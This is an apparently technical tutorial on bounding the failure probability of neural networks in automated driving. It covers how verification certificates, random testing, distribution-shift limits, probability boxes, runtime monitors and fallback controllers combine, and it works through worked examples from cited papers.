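A certificate also covers inputs that nobody sampled. A type of input that occurs once in a million has a 74% chance of being missed by 300,000 random tests, but a proof covers it if it lies in a certified box. This extra coverage lowers the bound only if the engineer can establish m without counting sampled inputs. If she knew the input distribution exactly, she could calculate m, and the limit of 3/n would not apply. A proof also remains valid if the traffic changes, whereas a random test is evidence only about the traffic it sampled.

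### Testing only outside U

The bound assumes that the network fails on every input outside U, and testing it there can replace this assumption. Suppose the engineer has already established that m = 10⁻³ and e = 10⁻⁶, and she wants to claim that p is at most 10⁻⁵. The failure probability outside U, f, then has to satisfy

0.999 × 10⁻⁶ + 10⁻³ f ≤ 10⁻⁵,

so f can be at most about 0.009. By the zero-failure bound, 332 failure-free tests outside U show this with 95% confidence. Random testing over the whole domain takes 299,572.

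The 332 inputs have to be independent draws from operation, so each kind of outside input must appear as often as it does on the road. Finding that many in recorded driving takes a long time, because only one input in a thousand falls outside U. The table shows how this changes with m, for the same target and e.

| Outside mass m | Highest allowed f | Failure-free tests outside U | Logged inputs needed to find them |
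|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹ | 9.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 32,919 | about 329,000 |
| 10⁻² | 9.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 3,324 | about 332,000 |
| 10⁻³ | 9.0 × 10⁻³ | 332 | about 332,000 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.090 | 32 | about 320,000 |

Better certificates reduce the number of tests but hardly change the amount of driving needed, because inputs outside the certified regions become rarer about as fast as the number of tests falls. This approach needs slightly more driving than random testing, because e uses up a tenth of the allowed failure probability.

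The engineer can also do this without estimating m. The probability that an input falls outside U and the network gets it wrong is mf. If no such failure occurs in n logged inputs, mf is below 3/n. She therefore needs about 333,000 logged inputs but labels only the 333 or so that fall outside U. The proofs replace tests on the other 99.9%, apart from the small error e.

She would need much less driving if she had a trusted simulator that could generate inputs outside U in their true proportions. She would set each of the two limits at 97.5% confidence to get 95% overall. If 3,687 logged inputs all fall in U, m is below 10⁻³, and if 408 simulated tests outside U produce no failures, f is below 0.009. About 4,100 inputs would then replace 300,000. However, her log would contain no inputs from outside U to compare with the simulator's.

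The engineer should also expect failures, because verifiers tend not to certify inputs where a network is close to changing its answer. Murray's figures for MNIST imply that his classifier mislabelled about 28% of the test images without a certificate, compared with 1.6% of all test images. Testing outside U would usually find a mistake within a few images, while random testing would need about 60. Even a network that meets the target can fail the test. If f were 0.001, nine times better than required, the chance of passing all 332 tests would be 72%. If the engineer retrains the network after a failure, she has to rerun the verifier and start the tests again.

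### Running the verifier around each sampled input

No practical set of fixed regions covers everything a camera might see. Researchers therefore draw sample images and use a verifier to check how the network behaves in a small ball around each one. The share of balls certified estimates the probability that the verifier could certify the next image. U is the set of all images around which the verifier would succeed, including unchecked ones, so a new image may lie outside every existing ball and still get its own certificate.

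Certifying that the network's answer stays the same under small changes to an image adds little to a claim about the failure probability p, because the engineer needs a correct label to check that answer, and with that label she could have tested the network directly. She does gain evidence about the effect of those small changes, such as sensor noise or tampering.

No useful classifier can be robust at every input, because a small change to an input near the boundary between two answers can change the answer. In *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (2025), Blohm, Indri and colleagues therefore relate robustness to the network's confidence, a score between 0 and 1 for its chosen answer. For each sampled image, they record this confidence and the distance to the nearest image with a different answer. They can then make claims such as "among images with confidence of at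 least 0.9, at most 1% are within 0.02 of a different answer".

One sample supports such claims for every combination of confidence and distance at once, up to the highest confidence levels that occur often enough in the sample. The required sample size doesn't depend on the number of pixels or the network's size. The stricter setting, which allows exceptions in at most 1% of predictions above a given confidence, requires 989,534 images, most of them needed to cover all combinations. If the engineer fixed one combination in advance, the zero-failure bound would need about 53,000 images for the same limit on the probability that an image is confident but insufficiently robust.

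Blohm and colleagues compared the claims with 10,000 unseen test images in each of 230 runs, and the images were consistent with the claims in 211 runs. In 80 runs, all on MNIST, they measured the distances with a verifier, and 78 were consistent. In the other 150, they used an attack, which searches for a nearby image with a different answer but can miss one, and 133 were consistent. The success rates aren't directly comparable because the verifier runs allowed 5% exceptions and the attack runs allowed 1%.

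The samples consist of copies of 12,000 MNIST or 10,000 CIFAR-10 images with random noise added. In the runs with 989,534 images, each original appeared 80 to 100 times on average, so the samples contain much less information about new photographs than their size suggests. The verifier runs used smaller samples of 31,635 images. A run on the larger of the two networks, which has 1.7 million parameters, took about four hours, or roughly half a second per image. That would be too slow for a car to certify every camera frame as it drives.

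In *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) drew their inputs from a program that generates handwritten characters in 50 classes. For each character, they estimated the share of small pixel changes that alter the classifier's answer. They used multilevel splitting, the rare-event method described earlier, for 60 characters and a regression to predict the share for another 740. The computation took just under two hours.

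| Largest allowed share of changes that alter the answer | Characters that meet it |
|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 95.0% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 86.4% |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 73.5% |

Applying splitting to every character in a smaller sample of 70 took slightly longer. At the 10⁻⁵ threshold, the standard deviation of its results between repetitions was 2.7 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for the combined method.

These figures are estimates, not proofs. A proof requires that no change alters the answer, so if the estimates are right, a sound verifier could certify at most about 73.5% of the characters. With proofs alone, the upper bound on the probability that random noise alters the answer would therefore be at least 0.265. The weaker requirement, with the threshold at 10⁻⁵, lowers that bound to about 0.05, because 5% of the characters exceed the threshold. Only proofs would help against an attacker who searches for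 the rare changes that alter the answer.

Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, show how to combine the two kinds of evidence. They consider the probability that a network correctly labels a randomly altered copy of a random image. If an image has a certificate and the network labels it correctly, the network also labels every altered copy correctly, provided the alteration doesn't change the true label. The share of such images in a random sample is therefore an unbiased estimate of a lower limit on this probability. This is the engineer's bound with e = 0, if she counts misclassified images as outside U.

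For images without a certificate, they test random alterations and decide whether at most a share κ of them cause mistakes, with a probability α of deciding wrongly. If a share A of the images pass, the lower limit is

(1 − κ)(A − α)/(1 + α).

The denominator should be 1 − α. A sign error in the derivation makes the limit lower than necessary, though still valid. With the default κ = α = 0.1, a network that passed on every image would get a limit of 0.74 instead of 0.90.

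The best of six training methods reached a lower limit of just over 90% on CIFAR-10, and the second best slightly over 80%. The method designed to make networks easier to certify had one of the lowest limits, even after Mu and Lim combined its certificates with the random tests, so making a network easy to certify doesn't necessarily make it more reliable under random changes. None of these limits is close to establishing a failure probability of 10⁻⁵.

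### Certificates as a reason for prior belief

In a Bayesian approach, the engineer could treat the certificates as a reason to believe, before testing, that the network is reliable, and then update that belief as the network operates without failures. This leaves open how much of her final confidence would come from the initial belief.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate this for a system with an unknown failure rate per hour. They describe the initial belief about the rate by a gamma distribution, a flexible family of distributions over positive numbers, with parameters a and b. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of at least another t hours without one is

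((b + t₀)/(b + t₀ + t))ᵃ.

For an observer with no initial information, the probability that a system will run another t hours without failure, after t₀ failure-free hours, is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 failure-free hours, the probability of a failure within the next 1,000 hours is therefore one half. Reaching a median time to failure of 10⁹ hours would take 10⁹ hours of failure-free testing, or over 100,000 years.

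Suppose instead that a manufacturer wants a median of 10⁶ hours after only 1,000 hours of testing. With a = 1, the median is b + t₀, so b has to be 999,000. The median was already 999,000 hours before the test, and the test raised it by only 0.1%. Littlewood and Strigini also conclude that, for these targets, the observer essentially has to believe the claim beforehand.

Such targets occur in practice. Littlewood and Strigini cite a limit for civil aircraft of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour, excluding software faults. A critical system that only just met this limit would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

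Finding and repairing faults also becomes less productive over time, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. Between the 40th and 130th failures of one command-and-control system, total testing time rose almost twelvefold, from 6,380 to 74,364, while the estimated mean time to failure rose less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054 in the same units.

An upper limit on p from certificates isn't enough to justify a strong initial belief. If the proofs show that p is at most 1.001 × 10⁻³, and the engineer considers every value up to that limit equally likely, she still needs about 300,000 failure-free inputs for a 95% probability that p is below 10⁻⁵. This is because those tests would have ruled out values above the limit even without the proofs.

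A belief that the network also works well outside U can reduce the number of test inputs she needs. Suppose she starts with a 90% probability that p is at most 10⁻⁶. To be cautious, she places that 90% at exactly 10⁻⁶ and the other 10% just above 10⁻⁵, where it is hardest to rule out with failure-free tests. She then needs about 83,000 failure-free inputs instead of 300,000. If she starts with 95%, she needs none, and if she starts with 50%, she needs about 327,000.

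She therefore has to justify the 90%. She could base it on the record of the process that produced the network. Littlewood and Strigini give (n + 1)/(n + 2) as the probability that a process succeeds again after succeeding n times out of n, when nothing else is known about it. Eight earlier networks that all met the 10⁻⁶ target would give 9/10. But to show by testing that they met it, she would need three million failure-free inputs for each network. She would also have to show that the new network is similar enough to the others for their record to apply.

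Littlewood and Strigini also see two problems with relying on proofs. A proof may contain an error, and finding the error doesn't show whether the failure rate is high or low. A proof also applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which may not match reality. The braking property had this problem on wet roads. Littlewood and Strigini thought proofs might eventually give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, but in 1993 they knew of no examples.

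They conclude that a successful process and a long failure-free test justify more confidence together than either does alone, but not dramatically more. Testing only outside U doesn't remove the difficulty. For a target of 10⁻⁹ per input, with m = 10⁻³ and e = 0, the engineer would need three million failure-free tests outside U, and would have to log about three billion inputs from recorded driving to find them.

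## When the input distribution is wrong

Every figure for the outside mass m depends on Q, the engineer's estimate of the input distribution, but the car's actual inputs come from P. Q can differ from P because the sample was finite, the data overrepresented some kinds of driving, or driving changed after the car went on sale. Collecting more data in the same way reduces only the sampling error.

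### Sampling error, bias and change

A way to calculate the sampling error in a crash risk comes from de Gelder and Op den Camp (2023), in *How certain are we that our automated driving system is safe?*. They multiply a scenario's hourly frequency by the probability that one occurrence ends in a crash, and they estimate a standard deviation for each source of uncertainty:

- For the frequency, they compare the counts from separate hours of recording.
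- For the distribution of gaps and speeds, they use *bootstrapping*. A program draws a new sample of the same size from the recorded scenarios, with repeats allowed, fits a new kernel density and recalculates the crash probability. The spread over many such samples shows how much the result depends on which scenarios the cars happened to record.
- For the simulations, they calculate the standard error of the average result.

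The bootstrap needs no new simulations. The program reuses the old results and changes their weights to match each new density.

Suppose cut-ins occur 4.7 times per hour, with a standard deviation of 0.4. The crash probability is 10⁻⁵ per cut-in, with standard deviations of 4 × 10⁻⁶ from the limited recordings and 3 × 10⁻⁶ from the limited simulations. The variances add, giving a total standard deviation of 5 × 10⁻⁶. The risk is then 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ crashes per hour, with a standard deviation of about 2.4 × 10⁻⁵. Unlimited simulations would reduce that standard deviation only to 1.9 × 10⁻⁵, so extra recordings would help more.

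The method supports claims such as 95% certainty that the fatality rate is below 10⁻⁷ per hour. In a case study of a controller for speed and distance in three types of scenario, the uncertainty fell with more data and more simulations. De Gelder and Op den Camp add that a reliable estimate would need much more data than they used.

Bootstrapping can't reveal bias, because every new sample comes from the same recordings. Suppose the engineer records only by day, when 0.1% of inputs fall outside the certified regions U. But 20% of driving takes place at night, when 1% do. The true outside mass is

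0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.0028.

If she samples 10,000 daytime inputs and 10 fall outside U, her 95% upper limit on m is 0.0017. If she samples a million and 1,000 fall outside U, the limit is about 0.00105. The larger sample moves the limit closer to the daytime value of m but further from the true value.

Even an unbiased Q can go out of date when electric scooters appear, a city lowers its speed limits, or the manufacturer starts selling the car in a country with more snow. A confidence limit calculated before such a change doesn't account for it.

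### What still holds

The proof for each of the 12,000 braking boxes holds whatever the traffic distribution, but the probability mass outside the boxes is calculated under P, so it can be wrong if P is wrong.

Whether the inside error e still holds under P depends on how the engineer established it. If she proved that the network makes the required braking decision everywhere in U, e stays at zero relative to that requirement. But an error rate of 10⁻⁶ from random testing is an average over the inputs that Q produces inside U, and it can rise to any value up to 1 if P puts enough weight on the inputs where the network fails. A change in conditions can also make a proved property too lenient, as wet roads did for the braking network.

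### How far the outside mass can move

Let A be the set of inputs outside U, and suppose Q(A) = m = 10⁻³. To bound P(A), the engineer needs a limit on how much P can differ from Q.

The *total variation distance* between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set of inputs. It is also the share of probability that would have to move to turn Q into P. If the distance is at most δ, then

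P(A) ≤ Q(A) + δ.

With δ = 0.01, the outside mass can rise to 0.011. This happens if 1% of the inputs move from inside U to outside.

Another possible limit is on the ratio of the densities. If P is nowhere more than c times as dense as Q, then

P(A) = ∫ P(x) dx ≤ c ∫ Q(x) dx = cm,

where both integrals run over A. With c = 5, the outside mass is at most 0.005.

The *Kullback-Leibler divergence* of P from Q is the average of ln(P(x)/Q(x)) over inputs drawn from P, measured in nats. Sorting the inputs into just two groups, inside U and outside it, cannot increase the divergence. If t = P(A) and the divergence is at most 0.01 nats, then

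t ln(t/m) + (1 − t) ln((1 − t)/(1 − m)) ≤ 0.01.

For m = 10⁻³, the largest t that satisfies this is about 0.0082. The order of the distributions matters. If the divergence of Q from P is at most 0.01 instead, t can reach about 0.0135.

The limits differ much more when the outside mass under Q is very small.

| Limit on the difference between P and Q | Highest outside mass if m = 10⁻³ under Q | If m = 10⁻⁶ under Q |
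|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance of 0.01 | 0.011 | 0.010 |
| P at most 5 times as dense as Q | 0.005 | 0.000005 |
| Divergence of P from Q of 0.01 nats | 0.0082 | 0.0016 |

If the engineer could justify only the limit on total variation, reducing m a thousandfold with more proofs would achieve almost nothing, because the 1% of inputs that might move could still land in the regions that remain unproved.

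The same reasoning applies to the whole bound, m + (1 − m)e, which is the probability that an input either falls outside U or causes a failure inside it. Because this is a single event, she adds δ only once and doesn't need to calculate the change in e separately. With e = 10⁻⁶, the bound rises from 0.001001 to 0.011001 for δ = 0.01, or to 0.005005 for c = 5.

A plain case doesn't need any of these distances. Suppose snow, which never appeared in the recordings, comes to make up 2% of driving, and half of the snowy inputs fall outside U. If the other 98% of driving stays the same, then

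m = 0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.5 ≈ 0.011.

If Q gives snowy inputs a density of zero, the density ratio has no upper limit and the divergence is infinite, so neither can bound the effect of snow. The total variation distance is 0.02, which gives a bound of 0.021. That bound is nearly twice the actual value because it covers the case where every snowy input falls outside U.

### What could justify such a limit

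The engineer could use samples from P to show that P is close to Q, but this takes far more data than bounding the outside mass directly. If she estimates the probability of each of the 16,000 braking boxes by counting n inputs, the average total variation distance between her estimate and P is at most ½√(16,000/n). This bound falls to 0.01 at 40 million inputs. She can show with 95% confidence that the outside mass is below 0.011 using only 271 inputs, if all of them fall in U.

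For camera images, the distances can be large even when the change is trivial. Suppose each of 784 pixels has independent normal noise, and a new camera shifts every pixel's average by a tenth of the noise's standard deviation. Nobody would notice the difference in one image, but the divergence is 784 × 0.1²/2 = 3.92 nats and the total variation distance is about 0.84. A limit of 0.01 on either would exclude the new camera, although the outside mass might hardly have changed.

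Before the car goes on sale in a new country, the engineer has no inputs from its operation there, but she can still find evidence about particular conditions. For example, she might learn from weather and traffic records that snow affects at most 2% of driving. This limits the outside mass to 0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 = 0.021 if everything else stays the same, an assumption she can't justify from those records.

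She can also work backwards from her claim to find how much the input distribution can change before the claim might fail. If she has to show that m is below 0.01 and her estimate is 0.001, the claim holds as long as the total variation distance is less than 0.009. She still won't know whether the distribution will change by that much.

Limits on the shares of broad groups are easier to defend. If fast closing made up 1% of the recorded inputs and traffic data suggest that it could make up 5% of driving, P can be up to five times as dense as Q in that group. The limit c = 5 holds overall if no other group's share grows by a larger factor and the distribution within each group stays the same.

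### Tests in the wrong proportions

Nuclear engineers face the same problem when they test a reactor's protection system. Each type of plant incident is a separate class of demand, and the tests may not contain the classes in their true proportions. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016) give a bound for this case in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*.

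Suppose class i has nᵢ tests, none of which fails. If its unknown failure probability is qᵢ, the probability of this result across all classes is at most

e^(−(n₁q₁ + n₂q₂ + …)),

where e is the base of natural logarithms. At 95% confidence, the method allows any values of qᵢ that keep this expression at 0.05 or more, so the sum n₁q₁ + n₂q₂ + … can be at most ln 20 ≈ 3. In operation, class i has probability pᵢ, and the system's failure probability is p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … . This is largest when the whole allowance of 3 goes to the class with the fewest tests relative to its use. Therefore

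failure probability ≤ 3 × (largest value of pᵢ/nᵢ).

If each class has the same share of the tests as it has of operation, pᵢ/nᵢ is 1/N for every class, where N is the total number of tests, and the formula becomes the zero-failure bound, 3/N. Otherwise, the bound is 3/N multiplied by the largest ratio of a class's share of operation to its share of the tests. This is the density-ratio limit applied to classes.

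Bishop and Povyakalo give an example with 3,000 tests in five classes, the rarest of which has six tests, or 0.2% of the total. If the classes occur in the same proportions in operation, the bound on failure probability is about 1.0 × 10⁻³. If the rarest class makes up 10.2% of operation, which is 51 times its share of the tests, the formula gives 50.9 × 10⁻³. That is about the bound that 59 tests (3,000/51) would give if their proportions matched operation. The exact calculation gives 40.1 × 10⁻³.

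Extra tests can protect against this. The next table shows the worst case if any one class might gain up to ten percentage points.

| Tests | Worst-case bound |
|---|---|
| Original 3,000 | about 40 × 10⁻³ |
| 300 more in the rarest class | about 2.3 × 10⁻³ |
| 300 more in every class | about 1.0 × 10⁻³ |

Running 10% more tests removes most of the problem, and running 50% more removes all of it. If the engineer knows only that no class makes up more than half of all operation, meeting a target of 10⁻³ with five classes would take 1,498 tests per class, or 7,490 in total.

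Miller and colleagues first proposed discarding tests that don't fit a new profile, and Bishop and Povyakalo later justified this formally. They also show that an earlier formula by Ehrenberger can give too low a bound. For the same example, they report that Ehrenberger's formula gives 2.07 × 10⁻³, but this figure seems to leave out the factor ln 20. With that factor, the formula gives about 6 × 10⁻³, still far below the exact 40.1 × 10⁻³.

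The engineer can apply the method to m by counting an input outside U as a failed test. Suppose 10,000 held-out inputs all fall in U, and 100 of them involve fast closing. The usual limit on m is 3 × 10⁻⁴. If fast closing makes up 5% of driving, the limit rises to 3 × 0.05/100 = 1.5 × 10⁻³, because 100 inputs can't rule out that 3% of fast-closing inputs fall outside U. Recording another 400 fast-closing inputs, all inside U, would bring the limit back to about 3 × 10⁻⁴.

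The limit can also be calculated from hours of operation instead of tests. Suppose a car drives 9,000 hours on motorways and 1,000 in cities without a failure. The limit is 3 × 10⁻⁴ failures per hour for that mixture, but it rises to 3 × 0.5/1,000 = 1.5 × 10⁻³ if customers drive half their hours in cities.

### Calculating with a set of distributions

The engineer can calculate with every distribution she considers possible, instead of choosing one Q and allowing for its error. *A Zonotopic Dempster-Shafer Approach to the Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks* (Goubault and Putot, 2024) gives the example of a normal distribution whose mean and variance lie in known intervals.

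If the gap has a standard deviation of 10 metres and a mean between 38 and 42 metres, the probability of a gap below 20 metres is between 1.4% and 3.6%. Repeating this calculation for every distance gives a lower and an upper cumulative distribution curve. The area between the two curves is a *probability box*, or p-box, and it includes every distribution whose curve lies between them.

A computer can represent a p-box by a *Dempster-Shafer structure*, a list of intervals with a probability for each. The structure leaves open where within an interval its probability lies, and the intervals may overlap. Suppose U covers closing speeds up to 30 metres per second, and the engineer has this structure:

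| Closing speed (m/s) | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 0.7000 |
| 8 to 20 | 0.2500 |
| 18 to 29 | 0.0490 |
| 28 to 35 | 0.0006 |
| 32 to 45 | 0.0004 |

The last interval lies wholly outside U, so m is at least 0.0004. The interval from 28 to 35 might contribute all or none of its probability, so m is at most 0.0010.

Goubault and Putot's method applies this to a network's output. It divides each input's range into intervals and combines them into boxes. For each box, it calculates a *zonotope*, a symmetric flat-sided shape that contains all the possible outputs and records how they vary together. The probability of an unsafe output is at least the total probability of the zonotopes that lie entirely within the unsafe region and at most the total probability of those that touch it.

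On one of the ACAS Xu networks, the method took 112 seconds to show that the probability of violating a safety property was at most 0.0276. It divided the five inputs into 5, 81, 38, 5 and 5 intervals, giving 384,750 boxes. The bound was about half that of ProbStar with its usual approximation, but still thousands of times higher than 10⁻⁵. The method also assumes that the inputs are independent of one another.

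Dropping the independence assumption can make the bound much looser. Suppose an input falls outside U exactly when the gap is unusually short and the closing speed is unusually high, and each condition has a probability of 1%. If the conditions are independent, m is 10⁻⁴. If the engineer knows nothing about their dependence, m could be anything from 0 to 0.01. On a small test network with 100 intervals per input, a simpler version of the method that tracks only intervals gave an upper bound on the probability of a low output of 0.07 with independent inputs and 0.26 with unknown dependence.

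A newer method, presented in *Propagation of interval belief structures and imprecise copulas for neural network verification* (Pifarre-Esquerda, Goubault and Putot, 2026), allows for partial knowledge of the dependence between the inputs. It describes this dependence with a *copula*, a function that combines the inputs' separate distributions into a joint one. An *imprecise copula* gives upper and lower limits on this function. The method also accepts limits on the probability of each interval instead of an exact value, as long as some set of probabilities within those limits adds up to 1.

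The engineer could use such uncertain probabilities for her three groups of traffic:

| Group | Share of inputs | Share of the group outside U |
|---|---|---|
| Queueing traffic | 50% to 70% | 0.01% |
| Ordinary following | 25% to 45% | 0.1% |
| Fast closing | 0.5% to 2% | 5% |

The highest m comes from giving as much probability as the limits allow first to fast closing, then to ordinary following. The shares are then 2% for fast closing, 45% for ordinary following and 53% for queueing traffic, and m is about 1.5 × 10⁻³. The lowest m, about 6 × 10⁻⁴, comes from shares of 0.5%, 29.5% and 70%, in the same order.

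Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues show how to carry the uncertain probabilities and dependence through each layer of a network. The resulting bounds hold for every distribution that fits the stated inputs. However, computation grows exponentially with both the number of units per layer and the number of intervals, which increases at each layer. They have not yet implemented the method or tested it on benchmarks.

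A wider set of distributions is more likely to contain P but gives a weaker bound. If every distribution in the set omits snow, the bound does not account for failures in snow, just like a bound computed from a single Q that omits it.

### Guarantees that depend on an assumption

Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, call efforts at robustness certification "necessarily futile". They distinguish claims about all inputs, about inputs that satisfy stated constraints, and about inputs that follow a distribution, which usually comes from the training data or the user. A claim of the third kind therefore gives no guarantee for inputs that follow a different distribution.

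One of their examples shows how much can depend on the input distribution. A classifier with a single input learns from five points and labels them all correctly, but its answer changes at about 0.6946, close to a training point at 0.7. No verifier could certify a region of radius 0.01 around any input between about 0.685 and 0.705, because the answer changes within that distance. With the same classifier and proofs, only 2% of operational inputs fall in this range if they are spread evenly between 0 and 1, but about 62% do if they follow a normal distribution with mean 0.7 and standard deviation 0.01.

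The objection rules out a guarantee that the network is robust at every possible input. The engineer's bound is still possible because it allows for inputs where robustness hasn't been proved, but the figure for p applies only if P equals Q or is within a stated distance of it.

### Watching for changes in operation

Once the car is in use, the engineer can observe P directly. She can estimate the current outside mass by counting inputs outside U, as she did with the held-out sample.

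Suppose her fleet reports 10,000 independent inputs each week. If m is 0.001, she expects 10 of them to fall outside U, and she raises an alarm if 21 or more do. While m stays at 0.001, the chance of a false alarm is about 0.16% per week, or about one every 12 years. If night driving raises m to 0.0028, as in the earlier example, the chance of an alarm is 93% each week. If snow raises it to 0.011, about 110 inputs fall outside U and an alarm is practically certain. Even then, the cars will have driven for up to a week with the higher outside mass.

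This alarm can miss a change inside U, such as the tenfold rise in fast closing considered earlier, so the engineer should also monitor the shares of the main groups. If she established e by random testing, she needs new labelled inputs from operation to check whether the error rate within a group has changed.

After an alarm, she has to re-estimate m from recent inputs. If she does this every week, she also has to divide the allowed chance of error among the weekly limits. For all 52 limits in a year to hold with 95% confidence, she would need about 6,900 inputs inside U each week to support a limit of 10⁻³, instead of the 3,000 needed for a single limit.

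Another approach is to detect when the car leaves its ODD. Christensen and colleagues designed their data-based ODD partly for this purpose. Each recorded condition gives a new one a similarity score between 0 and 1, and a formula combines the scores. Three scores of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, for example, give

1 − (1 − 0.5)(1 − 0.4)(1 − 0.2) = 0.76.

The monitor compares this total with the ODD's threshold. If a condition known to be outside the ODD scores too high, the method shrinks the reach of the record that contributes most and repeats this until the score is low enough.

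*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) describes a monitor for automated valet parking that starts from hazards instead. The paper traces a hazard, such as failing to detect a pedestrian, back to measurable conditions such as rain, fog, light and speed. A *Bayesian network*, which represents how uncertain quantities depend on one another, combines the current conditions with uncertainty about the data and the model. It estimates how likely the object detector is to work correctly and gives a variance for that estimate.

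They also use simulation results to refine the boundaries of the ODD automatically, which can produce strange rules. At high speed in heavy rain, one learned rule allows visibility up to about 2,615 metres but excludes better visibility. This probably reflects which conditions the simulations included, so an engineer should check the learned boundaries before relying on them.

A monitor changes P by removing some of the driving. Suppose it detects 90% of the snow in the earlier example and hands control to the driver, but also wrongly excludes 1% of ordinary conditions. The outside mass for the remaining driving falls from 0.011 to about 0.002, but the automated system is unavailable 2.8% of the time. An ODD monitor also can't replace a check for U, because a new type of scooter may appear in perfect weather on a permitted road and still produce inputs that no proof covers.

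### Handing uncertified inputs to a fallback

The car can use the check for U to decide which controller to trust. If an input lies in U, the network decides. Otherwise, a simpler *fallback* takes over, for example by slowing the car according to a fixed rule. If g is the probability that the fallback fails on an input outside U, the bound becomes

p ≤ (1 − m)e + mg.

With m = 10⁻³, e = 10⁻⁶ and g = 0.01,

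p ≤ 0.999 × 10⁻⁶ + 10⁻³ × 0.01 ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵.

This is 91 times lower than the bound without a fallback. The fallback also makes a rise in the outside mass less dangerous, provided e and g stay the same. If m rises to 0.011, the bound rises to 1.1 × 10⁻² without a fallback and to 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ with one.

The engineer has to measure the 1% on the inputs that trigger the fallback, because a test on ordinary driving could be very misleading. Suppose she shows that the fallback fails on at most one in 10,000 inputs from all driving. All of those failures could be among the one input in 1,000 that falls outside U, so g could be as high as 10⁻⁴/10⁻³ = 0.1. The bound would then be about 1.0 × 10⁻⁴, nine times the figure she hoped to claim.

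We should expect the failures to cluster in this way, because inputs outside U often involve unusual speeds, poor visibility or situations close to the boundary between two decisions. If low sun blinds the camera, a fallback that uses the same camera will have the same problem. Showing that g is at most 0.01 takes 299 independent triggering inputs without a failure. Finding that many in recorded driving means searching through about as many inputs as a random test of the whole system would need, as with tests of the network outside U. A fallback may be simple enough to analyse in other ways, though, and the engineer can repair it without retraining the network. She also has to test the complete system, because the fallback, like the network, affects later inputs.

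The value of g depends on P too. In the snow example, snow accounts for about 91% of the inputs that trigger the fallback. If the fallback fails on 10% of those inputs because the road is slippery, and still on 1% of the others, the bound is

10⁻⁶ + 0.00098 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 1.0 × 10⁻³.

The car is then back at the bound it had before, without either a fallback or snow.

A fallback also reduces availability. At 10 frames per second, a probability mass of 10⁻³ outside U puts an average of 36 frames per hour there. If they come in groups of five, the fallback takes over about seven times an hour.

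| Outside mass m | Bound with fallback | Takeovers per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 7 |
| 0.005 | 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 36 |
| 0.011 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 79 |

If each takeover stops the car for a minute, seven an hour would leave it stationary about 12% of the time. Unnecessary stops can also cause rear-end collisions, which the engineer has to include in g. Few customers would accept more than an occasional takeover. Limiting them to one every 100 hours would require an outside mass of about 1.4 × 10⁻⁶, or roughly 1/700 of the value that was enough for the bound of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵.
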